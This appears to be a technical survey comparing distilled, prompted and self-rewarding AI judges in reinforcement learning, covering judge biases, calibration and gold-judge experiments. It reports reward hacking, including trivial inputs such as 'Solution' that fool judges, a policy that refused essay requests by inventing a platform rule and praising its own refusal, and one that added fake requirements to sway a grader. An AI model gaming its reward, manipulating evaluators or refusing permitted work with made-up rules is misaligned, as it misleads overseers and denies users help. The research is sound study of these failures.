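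The two versions also used different prompts for the judge. In the distilled version, the judge wrote an explanation and then compared two summaries. In the direct version, it scored one summary at a time without an explanation. The small judge was poor at comparing pairs because of its strong position bias. Averaging over both orders leaves many of its labels close to even, so the reward model had little to learn from. Direct scoring avoids this problem. Some of the 60% may therefore come from switching from comparisons to scores, which developers could also do while distilling. A reward model trained on the same judge's 1-to-10 scores would have tested this.

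Lee and colleagues also trained two distilled policies that differed only in the labelling prompt. Raters preferred the policy whose labels came from the more detailed prompt, which also asked for an explanation, 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. These figures are almost the same as those for direct prompting over distillation, which suggests that the labelling prompt can matter about as much as the method.

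The result also applies only to a small judge, PaLM 2 XS. Lee and colleagues didn't try the larger PaLM 2 L as a live judge. It favoured one position in only 18% of cases, against 56% for PaLM 2 XS, so distilling its preferences should lose less. When they used PaLM 2 L to label the summaries for distillation, the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time. The policy trained with PaLM 2 XS as a live judge beat it 74% of the time, which suggests that direct prompting can make up for a weaker judge, although raters did not compare the two policies directly.

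For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. The trained policy beat that checkpoint 66% of the time, so a model can provide a useful reward for its own training without a stronger model. The distilled policy won 63% of the time, but its labels came from the much larger PaLM 2 L. No distilled policy was trained on the small judge's labels, so the dialogue results can't confirm the finding on summaries.

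### A small trained judge and a larger prompted one

The distilled judge did better in a more recent experiment. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science questions from the rubric dataset of Gunjal and colleagues. They changed only the judge and kept the policy, questions, GRPO settings and formula for combining criteria the same.

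In each distilled judge, a language model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and a small linear classifier turns the model's internal state into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. Only the classifier is trained, using verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It needed just 500 labelled answers, containing 3,766 verdicts on individual criteria, which cost about $2.43. The prompted judge, Qwen3-8B, had no such training and generated a 1 or a 0 for each criterion.

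GPT-4o then graded every trained policy on 100 new questions, with these results:

| Judge during training | Final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| Distilled, 0.6B parameters | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Distilled, 1.7B | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Distilled, 4B | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Distilled, 8B | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Prompted, 8B | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

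The 1.7B distilled judge produced a better policy than a prompted judge with nearly five times as many parameters. But their intervals overlap widely, and the configuration lists a single random seed, so a second run could reverse the order. At equal size, the prompted judge did better (0.594 against 0.506), although those intervals also overlap. Citing only the first comparison would overstate the evidence for distillation.

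The final grader is a more serious problem, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels for the distilled judges and graded the policies. If GPT-4o tends to accept vague explanations, the classifier can learn the same tendency, and the policy can then exploit it to raise its final score. The prompted judge wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it lacked this advantage. But the advantage wasn't enough by itself, since the 8B distilled judge also had it and produced the worst of the trained policies.

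Xie and colleagues made two other checks on the policy trained with the 1.7B judge. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, annotators preferred its answer in 72 cases and the untrained model's in 6, but the annotators were members of the research team. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Both checks suggest that the training worked, but neither included the policy trained with the prompted judge, so they don't show that training with the 1.7B judge worked better.

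The 8B distilled judge gave a weak result in live training, even though it agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often than the 1.7B version did on fixed answers. When Xie and colleagues inspected eight groups of four answers from late in training, they found that the 8B judge had given every answer a reward above 0.95. The rewards within a group had an average standard deviation of only 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B judge and 0.102 for the prompted judge. GRPO scales even tiny differences up to full-sized advantages, so the policy trained with the 8B judge may have been learning mostly from noise.

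*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes two measures that would reveal similar problems before a long training run. One is the share of answer pairs within a group that receive identical rewards, and the other is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Neither would fully detect the 8B judge's problem, though, if its rewards differed only in the fourth decimal place.

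The same eight groups also show possible signs of reward hacking. The 8B distilled judge gave an average reward of 1.000 and the 1.7B one gave 0.911, but GPT-4o gave the resulting policies only 0.506 and 0.643 on the test questions. The prompted judge's average reward of 0.706 was much closer to the 0.594 that GPT-4o gave its policy. The samples are small and come from different questions, but the results are consistent with a fixed classifier starting to overrate the policy's answers as they change. One answer from the policy trained with the 8B distilled judge repeated fragments of chat formatting and got zero from GPT-4o.

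Up to the checkpoint used for the comparison, the 1.7B distilled judge used 2.33 hours of judging time, while the prompted judge used 24.98 hours, 10.7 times as much. Total run time differed much less, at 8 hours 52 minutes with the distilled judge and 11 hours 12 minutes with the prompted one, because many judging calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to write answers and update its weights. Some of the speedup comes from using a smaller model and some from reading a probability instead of generating text. Xie and colleagues did not report the time for the 8B distilled judge, which would have separated these two effects.

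### Ethical reasoning, where both methods failed

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tried both distilled and direct rewards on ETHICS, a benchmark of human-labelled moral scenarios covering commonsense morality, virtue ethics, utilitarianism, deontology (duty-based ethics) and justice. They first fine-tuned Google's Flan-T5-XL on examples, then used PPO to train a separate policy for each of the five areas.

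Neither method worked. On virtue ethics, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 55.5% to 78.6%, but after reinforcement learning it fell to 56.4% with the distilled reward and 56.6% with the direct one. The pattern was similar in most other areas. The distilled policies were slightly more accurate on commonsense morality, deontology and justice, and the direct ones on virtue ethics and utilitarianism. The largest gap was on justice, where the distilled policy scored 59.5% and the direct one 57.0%. The paper's text says direct prompting did better on justice, but its figures show the opposite.

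The two judges differed in size and origin. The distilled reward model was Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters and learned from preferences from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The direct judge was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The direct version also used all of the training data for reinforcement learning, while the distilled version used some of it for earlier stages.

The accuracy figures are based on human labels, but the distilled reward models judged which policy gave better justifications. This should favour the distilled policies, which were trained on those models' scores, but the direct policies still won between 49.5% and 50.8% of comparisons in four areas, and 27.3% in utilitarianism. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues treat the small differences as noise, which seems right given how poor both sets of policies were.

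Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of Flan-T5-XL. But the same model had reached 78.6% on virtue ethics before reinforcement learning, so it could give the right answers and then lost that ability. They also report that both judges gave even well-reasoned answers only 0 to 0.3 out of 1. Low scores alone needn't do harm, since PPO compares each reward with a predicted reward. It would be more damaging if generic answers scored as well as careful ones, which they also suspect. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that AI feedback can undo useful fine-tuning than that one method is better than the other.

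### The policy's own judgments and those of larger models

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Grad2Reward* that using a much larger outside judge instead of a frozen copy of the policy helped only a little. They tested three larger judges on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy. They call using the frozen copy "self-judging", although this report counts it as a directly prompted judge. If self-judging suffered badly from shared blind spots, the larger judges should have helped a lot.

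After the judge decides that an answer meets a criterion, their method also calculates how strongly each token influenced the verdict and divides the reward accordingly. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

| Test | Untrained policy | Judged by its frozen copy, 1.5B | Judged by Qwen2.5, 7B | Judged by Llama 3.1, 8B | Judged by Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
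| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

Averaged over the four tests, the policy gained 10.3 points with a frozen copy of itself as the judge and 11.0 with the 30B judge, which is twenty times as large. The larger judge should have had an advantage, because the final grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, was apparently the same model. But the difference was only 0.7 points, which could easily be noise.

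Rubrics may explain why the small judge did so well, since checking whether an answer mentions a particular symptom is easier than deciding how good the whole answer is. The way Zhang and colleagues divide the reward also matters. With a single reward for the whole answer, the same policy scored 39.5 on HealthBench instead of 44.5. Their comparison of judges doesn't show whether a larger judge would help more in that simpler setup. A 1.5B policy may also make mistakes obvious enough for a 1.5B judge to catch, so the result might not hold for a strong policy whose errors are subtle.

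How developers use the policy's judgments can matter much more than the size of the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions about people's feelings, intentions and preferences, without using the correct answers for the reward. They ran each method with three random seeds. When the policy judged its own answers directly, accuracy on PrefEval, a test of adapting to a user's preferences, rose from 44.7% to 46.7%, but the score on UR-FUNNY, a test of recognising humour, fell from 63.1 to 60.4.

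Their own method also used the original policy, kept frozen, but gave it a more specific task. For each pair of competing answers, it wrote checks for evidence favouring one over the other, then looked for that evidence in the input. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, one check might be whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The policy trained with this reward reached 75.4% on PrefEval and 69.5 on UR-FUNNY. A language model graded PrefEval, while UR-FUNNY has human labels, so the improvement doesn't depend on one kind of grader. The method requires more judging for each question, but no larger model.

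### No trial of all three methods

No published trial seems to compare all three methods on one task. The closest is *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which compared self-rewarding with an outside reward model, Skywork-reward-7B, using Mistral-7B as the policy. Ordinary self-rewarding, in which the model grades its own answers in text, brought only limited improvement. Using DPO's implicit reward to choose the preferred answers worked better, and the outside reward model worked best, even though its training data came from elsewhere and included none of the policy's new answers. In this case, the judge's competence mattered more than whether it had been trained on the policy's latest answers.

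The paper's own version of self-rewarding makes the policy's two internal rewards (its written grades and its implicit reward) more consistent with each other. This version beat the outside reward model, so the ranking depends on which version of self-rewarding researchers test. The experiment did not include a separate, directly prompted judge.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) covers a different pair of methods. It uses DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from trained reward models or GPT-4o, which scores one answer at a time. The policy doesn't supply any of these preferences. GPT-4o's judgments are stored before training, so the setup can't show what a live judge would add.

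A full trial could start with one checkpoint as both the policy and the judge, as in the dialogue experiment of Lee and colleagues. Researchers would distil the checkpoint's scores into a reward model for the first run, prompt a frozen copy of the checkpoint in the second, and replace that copy with newer versions of the policy in the third. If the judge were asked the same question in every run, the gap between the first two runs would measure how much performance is lost through distillation, and the gap between the last two would show whether updating the judge helps. People, or a model unrelated to the judge, would need to grade the results.

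## Tests of judges on fixed sets of answers

Developers can test a judge without training anything. They collect answers that already have reference labels and ask the judge to assess each one. The labels may come from people, an answer key or stronger models. The judge's static accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the labels.

For pairs of summaries, Lee and colleagues turned each soft label into a choice and compared it with the human one. A preference of 0.6 for Summary 1 counted as a vote for Summary 1, and so did a preference of 0.99, so this measure ignores the judge's confidence. Many tests report Cohen's kappa instead, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

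$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both answers are equally likely to win, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time has a kappa of 0.5. If 90% of the answers in a test are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.

### Agreement with people

In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that larger judges agreed with human annotators much more often when comparing summaries. Agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 L, 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. An earlier estimate for the same dataset put agreement between people at 73–77%, so the largest judge seemed to do as well as a human annotator. But the test included only pairs on which the annotator had been confident. If the human estimate covers all pairs, the comparison overstates how well the judge does relative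 to people.

The prompt also mattered, though less than model size. PaLM 2 L reached 76.1% agreement when simply asked for the better summary, and the 78.0% came from detailed instructions plus a written explanation. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions, without explanations, reduced agreement to 69.8%. On dialogue, the best prompts reached 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

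Size matters much less when the judge can compare an answer with a reference solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 500 answers to reasoning questions. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached a kappa of 0.83, and the version with 72 billion reached 0.88. Only the smallest version, with 0.5 billion, did poorly, with a kappa of 0.10.

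### Benchmark scores in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on three widely used benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reference labels | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human preferences between chat answers | 0.376 | 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | Pairs with one objectively correct answer | 0.271 | 0.875 |
| RewardBench | Chosen and rejected answers on chat, safety and reasoning | 0.616 | 0.898 |

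On MT-Bench, judges next to each other in the ranking differ by only 0.6 points on average. This may be because people disagree about chat answers, which limits how well any judge can do. On RewardBench, the top seven judges are within 2.7 points of each other. The same models' scores are spread over 60 points on JudgeBench, which makes it the most useful of the three for choosing a judge, at least for tasks with right and wrong answers. The ranking also changes from one benchmark to another.

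*RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It uses new human prompts, whereas most benchmarks reuse prompts from other tests. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

Some newer benchmarks cover agents. *OSReward* (2026) ranked 27 general-purpose models by how accurately they judge agents that operate a computer. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first and GPT-5.5 second, but their developers have since released stronger models. GPT-4o ranked below GPT-5-nano, a much smaller and cheaper model. Researchers, including Xie and colleagues, still use GPT-4o as a reference.

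### Position and length

When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position again for 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S for 21% and PaLM 2 XS for 56%. In those cases, PaLM 2 L chose the first position 94% of the time, while PaLM 2 XS chose the second 99% of the time.

Newer models still have this bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs each and allowed no ties. The judges chose the same position in both orders for 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. For long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), however, DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for a position on summaries, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred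 the second.

These figures depend on the measure used. *Reliability without Validity* measures how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. This measure detects only an overall preference for one position. A judge that picked whichever answer came first for 20% of pairs, and whichever came second for another 20%, would score zero even though the order had decided 40% of its verdicts.

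Much of the bias seems to arise when a judge can't tell which answer is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and found inconsistent verdicts mostly on pairs of similar quality. A judge's overall rate of inconsistency only weakly predicted how well it ranked the texts.

A distilled reward model reads one answer at a time, so it can't learn to prefer an answer for its position. Averaging the labels from both orders leaves some near even, and these don't push the policy in a wrong direction. A live judge that compares pairs, whether a separate model or the policy itself, has to see every pair in both orders throughout training.

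Judges can still show position bias when they score answers one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled the order in which a rubric listed its five possible scores. An unbiased judge would choose each place in the list 20% of the time, but the judges favored certain places, which differed between models. Averaging ten judgments over balanced orders agreed detectably better with people than ten judgments in the usual order in 8 of 12 comparisons, and worse in none. Using this method with a live judge takes ten calls per answer instead of one.

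Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, as the overview in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes. This bias is harder to measure than position bias because longer answers often contain more useful content. *Reliability without Validity* uses the correlation between length and verdict, which can't separate a preference for length from a preference for useful content. People also prefer longer answers, so the bias may even raise a judge's static accuracy. All three methods can inherit it, since it depends on the answer itself and changing the order of the answers won't cancel it.

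### Preference for related models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether judges prefer their own answers to medical questions. It compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it, so that a model wouldn't look biased just for writing better answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent the bias.

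Judges may favour their own outputs because they prefer text they find predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours itself. Among the outputs that judges found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for medical ones. Predictability therefore can't fully explain the bias, at least for programming. When judges correctly identified a programming output as their own, the ratio was 1.88.

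Self-preference in a separate judge, distilled or live, rewards the policy for writing like the judge. In self-rewarding, the policy writes all the competing answers, so self-preference that raises every score equally cancels out. The judge might still score the most typical of its own answers higher, which would strengthen the policy's existing tendencies. Tests that compare answers from different models can't detect this preference for typical answers.

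Judges also favour models trained on their output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score is calculated for a pair of judges. It measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 10 points, or 20%, above it. The score is the mean of this excess over the two students.

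The score was 23.6% for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from older series by the same companies. The effect didn't appear for GPT-4o and Llama, where the score was −0.1%.

In the variant most relevant to distilled rewards, students learned by DPO from the judge's choices between answers rather than from text the judge had written, and the score was 5.2%. This suggests that preference labels transmit much less of a judge's style than its writing does, although Li and colleagues tested this on only one pair of judges.

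The leakage is hard to notice. Judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier told the three groups of students apart with 82.4% accuracy. A final grader from the judge's own family may therefore overrate the policy, whichever method supplies the reward.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao and colleagues found a more serious error when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution but kept marking these openings as correct.

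They then tested ten such inputs, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of reasoning questions. None of the inputs contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
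| 7B model distilled from Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added empty answers | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did and scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for this kind of checking, but it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Ordinary test sets contain hardly any answers like these, so the error barely affects accuracy on them. During training, though, a policy can learn to exploit the error on every question.

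Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts was not a reliable defence. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference, worked better for mathematics. On grade-school problems, it cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning problems, where the judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

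These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well reject the same ten inputs, but other phrases could still work. Zhao and colleagues found new ones by searching for text similar to the first ten. The risk is greatest for live judges, including a policy that judges itself, because the policy can keep trying variations against the same judge. Plausible wrong answers are a harder problem because a filter for empty text won't catch them.

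### What a distilled model learns from its teacher's errors

The distilled model in the table was trained on 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B, yet it accepts far fewer empty answers than its teacher. This is probably because those verdicts concerned ordinary attempts at solving problems, so they contained few examples of the teacher accepting a bare "Solution". The student also started from Qwen2.5-7B, which made this error much less often. For the version in the last row, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from real solutions to the training data, all labelled as wrong. None of them matched the ten test inputs.

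When a teacher's errors do appear in the labels, their effect depends on whether they are random. Suppose that people would prefer Summary 1 with probability $p$, and that the teacher reverses the preference at random in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. The average label is then

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it is 0.74. A reward model trained on enough similar pairs learns a score gap of about 1.0 instead of 2.2, but it still scores Summary 1 higher. Random errors shrink the gap without reversing it as long as the teacher errs less than half the time.

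Systematic errors don't average out. If the teacher prefers the longer summary whenever two are close in quality, its labels for those pairs all favor the longer one, and more data only teaches the reward model this preference more precisely. A live judge makes both systematic and random errors, but its random errors reach the policy directly as noise in the reward.

Lee and colleagues found weak evidence that random errors average out. Their smallest judge agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, and a reward model trained on its labels agreed on 66.4%. The improvement isn't certain because the two figures come from different test sets. But the judge's test set should have been easier, since it contained only pairs with confident human labels.

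### Tied scores and poor calibration

A judge can be accurate and still give GRPO little to learn from if it scores many answers equally. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* counted ties during early training, with eight answers per question. If six answers receive 0.8 and the other two receive 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. GRPO can still use the group because its rewards aren't all equal.

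In the standard setup, the judge considered one criterion at a time and explained its view before giving a true-or-false verdict. Between 26% and 38% of pairs were tied, and in 3% to 8% of groups every answer had the same reward. Small changes to the procedure could make such groups much more common. When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without explanations on medical questions, one policy had equal rewards in 38.8% of its groups and could learn nothing from those prompts. When Qwen2.5-3B checked all the criteria for a science question in one call, the share of groups with equal rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8%.

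Exact ties mainly affect judges that give verdicts or whole-number scores, whether the judge is a separate model or the policy itself. Yuan and colleagues had to drop prompts because of such ties. A distilled reward model with a continuous output rarely produces exact ties, but its scores can be so close together that GRPO amplifies noise, as happened with Xie and colleagues' 8B classifier.

Calibration concerns the size of a judge's scores. If a well-calibrated judge gives many answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by the judge's stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers:

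$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\big|$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the judge's average stated probability for them. A judge can have a low error without being useful. If 60% of all answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer a probability of 60% has an error of zero.

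Most calibration tests use fixed answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, also measured calibration on the policy's own answers to mathematics problems during training. They compared two ways of getting a probability from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, after adjusting both on the same labelled answers. Reading the probabilities of the next token, as Lee and colleagues do, gave a calibration error of 0.141, and a specially trained output layer gave 0.074. The output layer was still overconfident on problems that the policy usually failed, where it gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct and only 17% were. It is a product of the researchers' company, so an outside test would be useful.

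Poor calibration affects the three methods differently. In the distilled method, overconfident labels train the reward model to score answers too far apart, so Bai and colleagues clamped their labels. With a live judge, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes any exaggeration that widens all the gaps between scores in a group by the same factor. In self-rewarding, the judge keeps changing, so an adjustment fitted to one version may not suit the next.

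### Why accuracy is an incomplete guide

The two labelling prompts that Lee and colleagues compared show how accuracy can mislead.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels' agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's agreement with people | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Raters' preference between the trained policies | 41% | 59% |

Choosing the reward model with the higher accuracy would have produced the worse policy. The more accurate labels did lead to the better policy, but with only two policies this could be chance. Similarly, a reward model trained on human labels reached 79.3% accuracy, about five points more than the one trained on AI labels from the detailed prompt, but raters liked the two resulting policies equally. One possible reason is that the accuracy test used existing summaries, many of them written by other models, while each reward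 model had to score summaries written by its own policy.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) examined the question more systematically by comparing true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. It used two judges and two small policies on medical and scientific questions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

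Fewer ties probably explain much of the advantage of ratings with the stronger judge. If a criterion asks for three symptoms, a true-or-false verdict fails both an answer that names two and an answer that names none, while a rating might give them 7 and 0. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

The result needs some caution because several of the gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and accuracy was measured slightly differently for the two formats. A verdict had to match the majority of three stronger models, while a rating earned partial credit for being close to their average, so a rating one point away counted as 90% correct. This difference in scoring doesn't affect the comparison of policies, because the same outside model graded them all.

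Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with results after PPO training, and with results when a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor, citing earlier research, say that accuracy on reward benchmarks is a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results. Both claims may be true, because when a benchmark scores both very weak and very strong reward models, the correlation can be high even if the benchmark often misorders two that are close. Lee and colleagues' two reward models were less than four points apart, and many choices developers face, such as which prompt to give a judge, involve differences of about that size.

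## Training experiments with distilled reward models

Static tests can't show what happens when a policy trains against a reward model for thousands of steps, and having people score the policy at every checkpoint is expensive, so researchers often use a large model, called the gold judge, instead. The gold judge labels a set of answers. Researchers train smaller reward models to predict those labels, then train policies on the smaller models' scores. At intervals, the gold judge scores the policies' new answers. If the small model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking its reward.

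This design is close to how developers distil AI feedback in practice, but it can only reveal reward model errors that the gold judge doesn't share. If the policy learns to give answers that the reward model and the gold judge both overrate, both scores rise and the run looks like a success.

### The first gold-judge experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design at OpenAI. The gold judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each one, either with PPO or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

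The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first and $\beta$ how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies trained against them reached a higher peak gain at a greater distance. For best-of-n sampling the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000.

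More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, while making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy.

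Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out the gap between the gold judge's preferences and what people want. They also expected their policies to be too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold once policies could. Four years later, a policy with only 8 billion parameters behaved in a way very similar to such manipulation.

### Judges that learned the gold judge's reasoning

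In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons in text before it answers. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The smaller judges all started from Qwen3 models.

Non-reasoning judges, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The reinforcement learning mainly helped by cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B then trained as policies on the judges' scores, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

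All the judges without reasoning led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties of four strengths with that judge, and none helped.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. A 1.7B reasoning judge only made the hacking less severe. On the gold score alone, reasoning would seem to have solved the hacking problem.

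Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When prompted for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules forbade writing essays, made up such a rule, and added an assessment praising its refusal as correct. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b concluded that the refusal followed the rules and contained nothing adversarial, and gave it a 9. The policy responded this way consistently across the 100 answers the researchers inspected.

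In early runs, Liu and colleagues had seen answers written to manipulate the judge, so the judging prompt already called for very low scores for such answers. They added more specific warnings against this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The scores below are win rates adjusted for style.

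| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The policy in the second row, trained with a pairwise judge, learned a different trick. It invented requirements that its own answer already met and added them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark the other answer down. Without the style adjustment, this small model won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, ahead of every other model listed. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy, so the result may depend on the starting model.

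### Agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of training a judge. The agreement figures below allow for chance, and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Gold score fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Gold score fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking, low gold score |
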